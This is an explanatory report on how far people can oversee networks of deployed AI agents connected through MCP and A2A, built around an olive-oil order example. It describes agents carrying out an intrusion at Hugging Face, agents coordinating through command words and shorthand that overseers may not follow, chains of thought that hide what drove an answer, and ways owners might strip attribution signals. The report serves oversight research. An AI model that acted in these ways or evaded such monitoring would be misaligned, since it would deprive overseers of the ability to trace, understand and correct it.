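# Large networks of deployed AI systems and the limits of human oversight

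## AI agents, the networks they form, and what it means to oversee them

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act (run code, pay an invoice, send a message) as well as answer questions. An agent network is a set of deployed agents whose outputs become one another's inputs, whether or not anyone designed them as one system. Agents now buy from, sell to and instruct agents that belong to other people and firms. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) lists supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations as fields where companies already run such connections in production.

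These networks pose a problem for human oversight, which is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. A manager who delegates work can usually review it afterwards, or at least review part of it and ask about the rest. This is harder in an agent network because the rest often belongs to another company.

### Models, agents and steps

A model is the trained program that turns text or images into further text. Without tools, it can only recommend actions. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes such a model suggesting that a person open the calendar, create the ticket and send the email, which the person must then do. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database lookup or a payment service, that can carry out such steps instead. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the function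 and fills in its arguments. Ordinary software around the model executes the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose what to do next. This loop runs until the task ends or something stops it.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in their review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call the software around the model the harness. It holds the agent's memory, credentials, spending limits, retry rules and approval gates. Their unit of study is a configured system S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which the actions take effect, and U the user or institution that delegates authority. The notation helps prevent the common mistake of assuming that a test of the model is enough to tell how an agent built on it will behave. Researchers who redesigned the commands available to a coding agent changed how well it worked without changing the model.

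A step is one action or message by an agent, the smallest unit a person could check. Up to three parties are responsible for each step. The provider is the company that supplies the model, the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, and the principal is the person or body the agent acts for. One firm can fill all three roles. Zhu and Cai also have a separate category for people who fill none of these roles but still bear the consequences, such as a resident whose street is blocked by a misrouted lorry.

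### A shop reorders olive oil

This report uses one example throughout. A shop's restocking agent detects that olive oil is running low and orders forty cases from a supplier's sales agent. The sales agent books a lorry through a carrier's agent and triggers a payment company's agent, which debits the shop. The four firms' agents run on models from two providers, here called A and B.

| Agent | Deployer | Principal | Model from | Tools it uses |
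|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restocking agent | Shop | Shop | Provider A | Stock record |
| Sales agent | Supplier | Supplier | Provider B | Warehouse system, price list |
| Carrier's agent | Carrier | Carrier | Provider A | Lorry schedule |
| Payment agent | Payment company | Shop, whose account it debits | Provider B | Authorisation record, bank transfer |

The order takes fourteen steps. The restocking agent reads the stock record and asks for a price. The sales agent checks the warehouse, looks up the price list and makes an offer, which the restocking agent accepts. The sales agent then asks the carrier's agent for a slot, and that agent reads the schedule, enters the booking and confirms it. Finally, the sales agent requests payment, and the payment agent checks the shop's standing authorisation, moves the money and confirms. The linked record of all fourteen steps, across the four firms,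 is called the order's trace.

Google Cloud and PayPal are building a system for consumers in which shopping agents and merchants' agents deal with each other from product search to fulfilment, with a separate protocol to authorise payment, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The Linux Foundation says more than sixty payment and finance organisations support that protocol. Both bodies promote the standards they describe, so their announcements are good evidence that firms are building these systems, but not of how many orders pass through them.

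### The two protocols

Agents from four firms can trade only if their makers agree on a format. Most of that agreement comes from two open standards, one for how an agent connects to its tools and one for how agents connect to each other.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, covers how models use tools. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The application that contains the model connects to a server, a program that offers tools or data. The application requests a list of the server's tools and adds them to those the model can choose from. When the model picks one, the application sends the server the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the function and returns a structured result. The agent could read the shop's stock record this way.

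The Model Context Protocol (2026) project revised the standard in July 2026 so that each request is self-contained and the server need not remember the caller. A call is now a short web request containing the protocol version, the name of the calling application, the tool and its arguments (in the project's example, the tool is "search" and the argument is "otters"). If something must persist between calls, such as a half-filled order, the server can issue a reference that the model passes back with the next call.

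The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, covers delegation from one agent to another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, boils it down to four objects:

- An agent card is a file, usually at a fixed address on the deployer's website, that gives an agent's identity, its skills, where to reach it and how to log in.
- A task is a unit of work with its own identifier and a current state. It can be under way, completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, or it can pause to wait for input or for authorisation.
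- A message carries text, data or files between the two agents.
- An artifact is whatever the task produced.

In the example, the restocking agent reads the supplier's card, sends a message, receives a task identifier, and follows the task until an order confirmation arrives as its artifact. It learns nothing about how the sales agent produced the confirmation. Ghumare explains that A2A assumes an opaque partner, whose tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden, and the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "Opaque Execution" among its guiding principles. This suits the supplier, which would not want a customer's agent to read its lowest acceptable price.

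This kind of opacity matters for oversight because nobody will fix it as a bug. These networks have partial inspectability, meaning that each party can examine some of a network's steps but none can examine them all, and this lets competitors and strangers do business.

The protocols also don't verify the work. Zhu and Cai point out that logging in establishes who an agent is and a signature on an agent card protects the card from tampering, but neither shows that the agent is competent. A task is marked "completed" when the other side's agent reports completion, whether or not forty cases are actually on a lorry.

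### When a network becomes infrastructure

People call so many things infrastructure that the word is useful here only with three tests: other people build on the system, they stop noticing it until it fails, and they would find it very hard to stop using. Each test matters for oversight. A fault in a system that others have built on reaches people who never chose that system. Few people watch a system that goes unnoticed. And when a system is hard to stop using, someone who discovers a fault may have to go on living with it.

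*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) distinguishes closed teams of agents, which work under a single control plane, from open networks, which join agents from different developers. An administrator uses the control plane to set permissions and manage the whole team. A supplier might, for example, have a closed team of five agents that draft, check and file its own invoices. The supplier's staff may well forget the team exists and find it painful to replace, so it can become infrastructure for them. But no outsider builds on it, and if nobody inspects it, that is because nobody at the supplier has taken the trouble.

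A social site for bots, where agents with different owners read and answer one another's posts, is much closer to an open agent network, but it still fails the tests. No deliveries would be late if the site went offline for a week, and an owner could withdraw an agent and lose very little. That could change without anyone deciding that it should. If restocking agents began to consult the site for warnings about unreliable suppliers, shops would depend on it, most of them without knowing it.

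A model that thousands of products call meets every criterion. Firms build on it, and their customers seldom know which model runs behind a shop's website. Switching models is laborious because performance depends on both the model and its harness, so the deployer has to test the new combination. But a popular model does not by itself form an agent network, since two products can call it without ever communicating. They are linked by their shared dependence on it. For example, the restocking agent and the carrier's agent both run on provider A's model, so an outage there would stop both at once, even though the shop and the carrier have no contract with each other.

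Being a network and being infrastructure are different properties, and the hard cases for oversight have both. The tool protocol is becoming such a case. Its maintainers now promise at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature, which is worth promising only to users who cannot easily switch to something else.

### How large these networks are

Public figures on scale are plentiful and mostly measure something else.

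The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project counts close to half a billion downloads a month of the main MCP software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that downloads grew fourfold within the year. Downloads don't measure the number of agents, because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Guo and colleagues collected 17,630 listings from six MCP marketplaces in 2025, but only 8,060 servers remained after they removed placeholders, inactive copies and projects without working code. More than a fifth of those servers had not been updated in over a year. Usage data from a single company is more informative. Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, says in the protocol's release announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries its service receives each month.

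The best-known figures on web traffic come from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites and so can count what reaches them. On 3 June 2026 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots were producing more web traffic than people. Wheatley (2026), in *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans*, puts the shares at 57.4% for bots and 42.6% for people. At the end of September, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), automated visits still made up more than half of the traffic reaching its customers' sites, and AI agents were the fastest-growing part.

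Bot traffic includes much more than agents. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot vs. Mensch*, the page that displays the live split, counts all non-human traffic as bot traffic, including search-engine crawlers and tools that test whether a website is up. Much of the remainder gathers text for training models. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* attributes 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 to AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025. Agents that carry out tasks in a browser made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, which uses records from the security company Human Security. Given what Cloudflare observes, that share has probably grown since.

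It is doubtful even that bots only recently began to make more than half of web requests. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that in Cloudflare's 2025 data people made 43.5% of requests for web pages, bots unrelated to AI 47.9%, Google's crawler 4.5% and AI bots 4.2%. On those numbers, people were already a minority, and AI bots contributed little to that. Prince himself called the data "a bit messy".

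The bot share also depends on which requests are counted. The 57.4% figure covers requests for web pages. For all web requests, TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) uses the same Cloudflare source and finds a bot share of about 35% in the third quarter of 2026. An agent can also inflate the count with a single errand. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) contrasts a person who opens five tabs to compare cameras with an agent that fetches thousands of pages for the same purpose.

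The deeper problem with using bot requests to measure agent networks is that they are not interactions between agents. When a crawler fetches a page, no agent on the other side weighs the request, and nothing has to be passed on to a third party. Cloudflare's headline figure also misses most of the traffic that does connect agents. Botcrawl, a small site critical of Cloudflare's claim, notes that the figure excludes requests between programs, and MCP and A2A messages are such requests. The olive oil order could be completed without adding a page view to Cloudflare's chart. The figures support the modest claim that agents are a fast-growing presence on the web and that firms have adopted the means to connect them, but none of them measures exchanges between agents with different owners.

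### Seeing, judging and intervening

Oversight requires being able to see what happened, judge whether it was right, and stop or correct it while that still helps. Seeing requires access to a record, and judging requires knowing what should have happened. A person can have any one of these three abilities without the others.

In the olive oil order, the abilities to see, judge and stop a mistaken order are split across four firms. The shop's owner would know at once that forty cases is far too many for a shop that sells six a month, but may see the order only when the lorry arrives. A dispatcher at the carrier can see the booking and cancel it, but cannot tell that the quantity is wrong. The payment company can block the transfer, but sees only a sum within the authorised limit.

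Cancelling a task may also fail to stop it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets one agent request the cancellation of a task it gave to another, but warns that the request may fail because the task has already finished or the other agent doesn't support cancellation at that stage. The request covers only that task. The carrier's booking is a separate task between the supplier and the carrier, so the shop has to trust the supplier's agent to undo it. Zhu and Cai caution against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

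Firms arrange human oversight in two main ways. A person either approves each step before the agents take it, or monitors the agents as they act and can stop them. If an agent tries to place an order while its owner is asleep, the order waits until morning under approval but goes through under monitoring. Approval requires attention in proportion to the number of steps, and people who face too many requests may approve them without proper review, as Zhu and Cai note. Monitoring requires less attention, but it works only if somebody notices a problem in time and the damage can be undone.

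Many systems mix the two and request approval only at important steps. The July 2026 version of MCP lets a tool pause mid-call to request confirmation. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this before creating a project that costs money or running a query that would delete data. A2A tasks can pause for input in a similar way, but the A2A specification defines the client, which receives these requests, as "an application or agent", so a request may never reach a person. If the carrier's agent asks whether delivery on Thursday will do, the question goes to the supplier's sales agent, which may well answer it.

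### The argument

Put together, these points suggest an argument about what reliance on a large agent network can rest on.

1. Each party to the network sees only part of it.
2. People cannot check even the part they see.
3. Sound parts do not guarantee a sound whole.
4. Therefore reliance on the network cannot rest on checking each step.

In the example, the shop is party to four of the fourteen steps: reading the stock record, asking for a price, receiving the offer and accepting it. The carrier and the payment company are also party to four each, and the supplier, at the centre, is party to nine. No one is party to all fourteen. The AI Agent Index catalogues what developers choose to publish about their agents, which is not a record of what those agents did on a given day.

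The four firms could pool their records, so the argument also depends on its claim about human capacity. If the shop reorders two hundred products a week this way, that makes 2,800 steps, and a person would need more than 23 hours to read them at half a minute each. Even the shop's own 800 steps would take nearly seven hours. Software can read them faster, but then the owner relies on the software, and that reliance also needs to be justified.

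The claim about parts and wholes concerns a different failure, in which every step follows the rules but the overall result is unacceptable. The restocking agent might resend an order if no confirmation arrives within an hour, in case the first message was lost. The sales agent might treat every order as new, because customers sometimes order twice. If confirmations are slow one evening, the shop could receive eighty cases. A reviewer who checked each step against the rules of the firm responsible for it would have approved them all. Zhu and Cai likewise observe that a sequence of individually permitted tool calls can produce an outcome that nobody would have permitted.

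Two independent arguments support the conclusion. If nobody can check every step, reliance cannot depend on someone having done so. Even if someone could, checking every step would not be enough if it still missed the double order. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to show that complete checking is both feasible and sufficient.

The argument rules out only one kind of reason for relying on agent networks, and it does not make relying on them unreasonable. People rely on bridges and blood tests they have never inspected, and they often have a warrant for doing so, meaning a good reason to rely on a result one has not checked oneself. The argument also depends on size and ownership, since its claims about seeing and checking can be false of a small network. If a shop places three orders a week with a single supplier that is willing to open its logs, the owner has 42 steps to read and could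 get through them in about twenty minutes.

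## What can be seen of an agent network, and by whom

No firm in the olive oil order is party to more than nine of its fourteen steps, so each sees only part of the network. How much this matters depends on why the other steps are out of sight. Some are hidden only because nobody has asked for a record, while others would remain unclear even to someone who had every record.

### Five obstacles to inspection

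Five different things stop people from inspecting an agent network:

- Different firms hold the records. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that the history of a task can end up split among several agents, with no complete record anywhere. This happens even inside one company. Between companies, nobody has the authority to collect the pieces.
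- Some agents do not identify themselves. The supplier may be unable to tell whether an order came from the shop's agent, from a person or from an impostor.
- There are too many steps to read. The shop's two hundred weekly reorders already make 2,800.
- The inner workings of models resist interpretation. A model computes its output from billions of numbers, and no single one of them stands for "order forty cases". Researchers can translate parts of a model's internal state into plain language, as Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) notes, but this falls well short of a full account of why the model chose forty.
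- People cannot always read or trust what agents write. Messages between agents may use unfamiliar shorthand, and an agent's stated reason for a step may not be what produced it.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called a chain of thought. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites a warning that these chains are growing longer and more complicated, with thousands of words for a single action. The text also may not match the computation behind the action. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, but their stated reasons almost never mentioned the pattern.

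Pooling the four firms' records would remove the first obstacle, and a reliable identity scheme would let the supplier see who was ordering. Neither would help the shop's owner find out why the model chose forty.

### Opacity, secrecy and unpredictability

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a definition that covers all of these cases in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to accept its result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

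On this definition, opacity is relative to a person and a time. The carrier can see the lorry schedule but the shop cannot, though the shop could see it tomorrow if the carrier opened its system. The definition is also limited to what is "relevant". The shop doesn't need to know when the carrier's agent read the schedule, but it may lose a good deal if it doesn't know that the sales agent treats every repeated order as new. A partial view is therefore a problem only where the hidden part affects the result, although someone who cannot see that part may not be able to tell whether it does.

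Secrecy differs from opacity because it requires someone who knows a fact, such as the supplier's lowest acceptable price, and withholds it. The order as a whole can be opaque to everyone even if nobody is hiding anything, so it might remain opaque even after everyone disclosed all they knew.

Being able to see inside a system is different from being able to predict what it will do. Nobody can predict the draw of a lottery machine with glass walls, though everyone can see inside it. Most users of a pocket calculator could not explain its circuits but know that it will add correctly. A shop that has placed ten thousand orders may likewise predict quite well how the next one will go without ever seeing inside the supplier's system.

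### Who can see what in the olive oil order

In the table below, the shop appears twice because its records and its owner's view of them are different things.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A | Text entering and leaving its model for the shop and the carrier | What the agents' tools actually did; calls to provider B's model |
| Shop, as deployer | The restocking agent's instructions, tool calls and messages | Why the model chose forty; how the sales agent set its price |
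| Shop's owner, as user | Whatever the agent's screen displays, perhaps only "40 cases ordered" | The steps behind that line, unless the owner opens the logs |
| Supplier, as counterparty | The order, its own price list and warehouse, the booking and payment requests | The shop's stock record; whether anyone at the shop approved the order |
| Regulator | Records that it obtains after a complaint | Which firms took part, until one of them names the others |

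A deployer sees more of an individual agent than anyone else does. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that a deployer can by default see all the inputs and outputs of an agent it runs, while a tool's provider sees only the requests to that tool.

However, a provider may handle more of the order than any trading firm does. Provider B's model runs both the sales agent and the payment agent, so it processes text about eleven of the fourteen steps. If all four agents used the same provider, that company would process text about all fourteen.

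This complicates but doesn't refute the claim that everyone sees only a part. The calls arrive under separate accounts, nothing marks them as parts of one order, and Anthropic has found that it cannot reliably link its customers' calls into sessions. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) adds that a provider sees the calls to its model but not the tools or the outside world. If the warehouse system wrongly reports forty cases in stock, provider B may have a record of the number but cannot tell that it is wrong.

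### What developers publish

A shop that wants to buy a restocking agent can at least read what its developer discloses. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined how much developers disclose. From 95 candidates, they selected 30 widely used, general-purpose agents: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents. For each one, they filled in 45 fields on matters such as its underlying model, stop controls and safety tests. They relied on public documents and letters to developers, and did no testing of their own. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, and commented substantively on only four of the 30.

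The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%. Among the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, they found none for 135, or 56%. This share was highest, at 66%, for the business platforms, which a shop or supplier would most likely use. Twenty-five of the thirty agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and only four had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. A document about the model alone does not cover the effects of the harness.

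The Index also covers how the agents connect. Twenty of them support MCP, the protocol for tools, and six support A2A, the protocol for exchanges between agents. Nearly all depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, although nine let the customer choose among providers. One advantage of this shared dependence is that inspectors can concentrate on a few models.

A blank field means that the researchers found no public statement, and the developer may have run tests that it never published. The entries also stop at the end of 2025, so the protocol figures in particular are probably out of date. Still, the Index shows that the public record often gives outsiders little information for judging these products. Even buyers may lack information. According to Staufer and colleagues, customers of a business platform can't inspect the model, and the platform company can't anticipate every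 use that customers make of its agents.

### Recognising an agent

A firm can be part of an agent network without realising it. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers starts dealing with an outside agent as soon as a customer delegates the job to one. Twenty-one of the thirty agents in the Index have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI.

Websites usually recognise software by its User-Agent string, a line in each web request where the sender names itself and can write anything. Seven of the indexed agents have a published list of internet addresses that a site can use to check the name. Six use names that resemble the Chrome browser's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm their origin with a public key.

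In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how websites respond to an agent that gives its name without proof. They fetched the same pages at nearly the same moment with programs that differed only in their User-Agent string, and repeated the browser fetches to measure how much each page changes on its own. Of 4,705 popular sites, 21% refused a program identified as ChatGPT-User, while 0.5% refused one identified as Firefox. When the same program was identified as Chrome, 61% of the refusals of AI names disappeared.

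Most of these sites seem to have been rejecting the unproven claim. The researchers had Anthropic's own page fetcher, which works from a published address, request 180 pages that their imitation of it had been refused, and it received 77% of them. About a fifth of sites also refused a false claim to be Google's crawler. Still, the sites' defences give some small operators a perverse incentive to leave their agents unidentified, because an honestly labelled agent loses access unless it can prove the label, and it can regain access with a false one.

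The study also found rare cases in which the agent's user would have seen a different page. One major news publisher sent a page of text sponsored by a bank to every program with an AI name, but not to browsers. A person who followed the agent's link to check its answer would not have found that text. The researchers confirmed only four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the browser's copy.

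A website can also try to recognise an agent by its behaviour. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a test site and recorded how six kinds of web agent, human visitors and ordinary crawlers used it. Gemini's and Claude's agents sent almost identical network traffic but differed in how they moved the mouse and pressed keys. A simple classifier that combined timing, connection details and on-page behaviour identified every type correctly. However, the test used a controlled site and common instructions, and accuracy was much lower after only three requests. The method identifies an agent's make but not its owner.

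### From an agent to its owner

Finding an agent's owner is a separate problem, which Chocron and colleagues call agent attribution. Their example is a 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own evaluations. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, so it became clear that OpenAI's agents were responsible only when the two investigations connected.

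The victim sees the harm and the provider has the account, so the researchers propose a way to match them. Suppose an unknown agent floods the carrier with false bookings:

1. The carrier reports the problem to a body with authority to investigate, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body places a distinctive string, for example a made-up reference number, in a reply that the agent will read.
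3. The agent's harness passes the reply to its model, so the string enters the provider's log.
4. The investigators send the string and a narrow time window to the provider, which searches its log and finds the account.

An owner who wants to avoid detection could rewrite incoming text before the model receives it. To counter this, the researchers hide the signal in things the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone in a phone call, so that removing the signal also damages the agent's work. They report near-perfect detection with plain strings when the owner doesn't try to avoid it, and say the subtler signals remained detectable despite attempts to disguise them.

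The method needs an honest provider that keeps logs, and an agent that is still active and will read what the investigators plant. It does not work on an agent whose owner runs the model on private hardware. It also does not reconstruct a trace. It would link the false bookings to an account, but investigators would have to repeat the method for each of the other agents to learn which had taken part.

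### The agents' shorthand

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that AI agents had invented private languages. A typical headline was Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026). The reports were based on *Emergence World 2*, a preprint from the New York company Emergence. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) describes the study's design. The company placed ten identical agents in each of eight simulated worlds and observed them for 16 days. Seven worlds each ran on a single model, and the eighth ran on a mixture. The agents had more than 120 tools and access to real news, and nobody told them to develop a language.

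The share of messages that the researchers could not understand rose within days to about 55% in the Gemini world, 50% in the GPT world and over 40% in the Claude world. It reached 20% with DeepSeek and stayed under 5% for almost the whole run with Qwen and Mistral. The Grok world collapsed on the fourth day. The researchers could work out what some expressions meant. In the GPT world, "clean null", which the agents used 863 times, meant that someone had checked for a signal and confirmed there was none. The researchers could not interpret others, such as "mouthless action-change".

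The headlines overstate the study's findings. Andrea Baronchelli, who has spent two decades studying how groups settle on shared words, notes that Emergence ran each world only once, so nobody knows how reliably the effect recurs (Baronchelli, 2026, *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*). He adds that the study shows neither a wholly new language nor any deliberate attempt to hide. Some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. He would also expect shared expressions, because agents that meet repeatedly and remember earlier exchanges can use them to avoid explaining everything again.

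Counts of repeated phrases are weaker evidence of unreadability than they seem, because a group can repeat a catchphrase constantly and remain easy to follow. The most quoted example, "the ledger remembers", appeared about 5,000 times. Tech Times UK attributes it to the Mistral agents, whose world was one of the most readable. The share of unreadable messages matters more, and it depended heavily on the model.

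An overseer can also miss a convention when every word is in plain English. In the Hugging Face incident, agents coordinated on a shared message board, where words such as HOLD and VETO came to work as commands, according to Baronchelli's account of an independent investigation. An overseer could have read those messages without knowing that other agents would obey them. Schmidt Sciences also worries that a person cannot take over from an agent partway through a job if the earlier exchanges make no sense. Its researchers have built a platform, GlossoGen, to study changes in agents' language in repeatable experiments. In one scenario, a stranger and a distant doctor must save a sick alien, whose condition worsens when communication is slow, so short messages help.

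This kind of drift has little chance to develop in the olive oil order because the agents belong to different firms and exchange only a few messages per order. It is more likely in a closed team with a long shared memory, like the supplier's five invoice agents. One defence is what Reid and colleagues call a structured handoff, a fixed form with named fields in place of free text. A quantity field containing "40" needs no deciphering. But it doesn't include the reason for that quantity, and a question that fits no field still has to be written in ordinary prose.

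### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues propose three measures to increase visibility, which they define as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They distinguish visibility from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output. Their measures could therefore do much to fix missing names and scattered records, but little to explain how models work internally.

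An agent identifier is a label on an agent's outputs. Its designers have to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that an agent is involved. For a request to another program, the label could be a line in the request's header. It could also link to a card that describes the agent's permissions, past incidents, test results and the people accountable for it. A2A's agent card already covers identity and skills, but the supplier would learn much more from this card about the agent placing the order.

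In real-time monitoring, software examines an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks some of it. This works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap, because the software has to decide at once. Monitors can also combine information from several agents to look for problems, such as price-fixing, that appear only in a group's behaviour. Activity logs are records for later use. The deployer and the companies that provide the tools each keep one, with more detail when the risk is higher, and investigators can combine them after something goes wrong.

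The double order from the previous section, in which the sales agent treats a resent order as new, shows how the measures would work together.

1. Both orders carry the restocking agent's identifier, and the supplier's agent passes it on with each payment request.
2. The payment company's monitor detects two equal debits from the same agent on the same evening and holds the second until the shop approves it.
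3. If nobody wrote such a rule and both debits go through, the shop complains when eighty cases arrive.
4. An investigator uses the identifier to find the matching entries in the firms' logs. The shop's log shows one intended order and one repeat, and the supplier's shows two new orders.

The investigator could not explain the mistake from any single log. They need the identifier to match the logs to one another, so each firm's agent has to pass it on unchanged to the next.

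### Privacy, trade secrets and agents outside any registry

If agents do much of a person's work, a record of the agents is nearly a record of the person. Governments or deployers could use it for surveillance, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. They propose limiting both the number of records an inspector receives and the detail in them. A regulator might ordinarily get only totals, and have to show a compelling need before seeing anyone's name. Monitoring can also run without storing anything, which suits customers who pay for a service that keeps no logs, but then an investigator has no logs to search for a planted string. In 2024, Google's no-logging service kept records for 72 hours, which would leave very little time to trace an agent.

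Companies have a similar objection about trade secrets, since a supplier's full log could reveal its lowest price to a customer or a rival. Firms could instead share only the messages they sent each other, which both sides already have, and give each order a common reference number. This would protect the price and still reveal the double order. It would not reveal the sales agent's rule about repeats, so the supplier might have to show that rule to a neutral third party if a dispute depended on it.

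The hardest objection to answer is that the people most worth tracing may never register. Anyone can download an open model and run an agent on private hardware, with no deployer to attach an identifier. Chan and colleagues reply that deployers probably handle a substantial share of agent activity, because the most capable models are available only through them. They add that large private operations usually rent computing power from cloud companies, which could notice them. The argument about deployers weakens as downloadable models improve, and cloud companies would not see a small agent running on a home computer.

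Services could instead refuse any agent that does not identify itself, which would give owners a reason to register. The refusals Chen and colleagues measured suggest that this favours large vendors, who can publish address ranges for sites to check. Signed requests would be fairer, since any operator can publish a key without owning a block of addresses. But operators can choose not to sign, so a site that wanted to exclude every unregistered agent would also have to refuse unsigned visitors who appear to be using ordinary browsers, and most of those may be people.

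## How much checking people can do

Pooled records and reliable identifiers would let people see more of an agent network, but would also give them more to read. The argument's second premise is that people cannot check even the part they see. Whether this is true depends on how much they can read and how well they judge what they read.

### The reading calculation

Suppose 100 agents each produce 1,000 words of records a minute, counting their messages, their tool calls and the results that come back. Keeping up with the total of 100,000 words a minute would take 400 people reading continuously at 250 words a minute, with no time to judge what they read. In general, N agents that each produce w words a minute need N × w / r readers, where r is the reading speed in words a minute. N and w can both keep rising, while r stays roughly constant.

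The figures in that example are invented, but Anthropic has made a similar calculation about its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents write. According to *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), reading one week of a person's agent output would take 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. At the same reading speed of 250 words a minute, 424 hours comes to about 6.4 million words, enough to occupy ten or eleven full-time readers for each engineer or researcher.

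Anthropic makes these agents and uses them unusually heavily, so most firms' figures are probably well below its own. On the other hand, 250 words a minute is a reading speed for ordinary prose, and a reviewer looking for mistakes in code has to read more slowly.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, each instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take a person nearly ten minutes to read. Experts, who are best able to spot a mistake, typically had about 3,200 words to read per instruction, roughly five times the 600 that novices had.

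Waiting for people also slows agents down. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for human input accounts for 80% of session delays at Anthropic. One engineer quoted by Hochstein compares the agents to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. A person with thirty such requests has to open each one to find out which matters. A firm that wants to avoid these delays also has a reason to stop agents from asking.

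This arithmetic rules out reading everything, but few managers read everything their human staff write either. They read what seems important and trust the rest. Whether this approach can work for agents depends partly on how reliably people catch mistakes in what they check.

### Vigilance and automation bias

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Norman Mackworth tested it for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines, and published the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which it did only now and then. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

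The shop's owner has a harder task from the start, because everyone in that experiment knew exactly what to look for, while a bad order might have a strange quantity, a wrong address or a price that is slightly too high. Reading orders is less monotonous than watching a dial, though, so the decline may be slower.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can affect people who are wide awake. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), with 80 students on a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and half also had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed a response. When the aid gave no prompt for an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, while those without it responded to the same events 97% of the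 time. The aid also sometimes recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students followed about two-thirds of those recommendations.

Research on doctors shows why automation bias is harder to measure outside a laboratory. Campagner et al. (2026) examined four medical studies covering 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions. Clinicians agreed with the AI up to 81% of the time, but how appropriately they relied on it varied. Agreement alone doesn't show automation bias, because the advice may have been correct. Researchers also have to know when it was wrong.

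The restocking agent could produce the same effect by showing its order with a short explanation, such as "40 cases, based on expected summer demand". An owner who would never have chosen 40 unprompted may then look for reasons why 40 makes sense. Rest would not prevent this, because fatigue isn't the cause.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without properly checking them once there are too many. Some of the best evidence about it comes from coding agents, which until recently asked their users for permission throughout the day.

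Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are routine and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. It is more telling that by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer.

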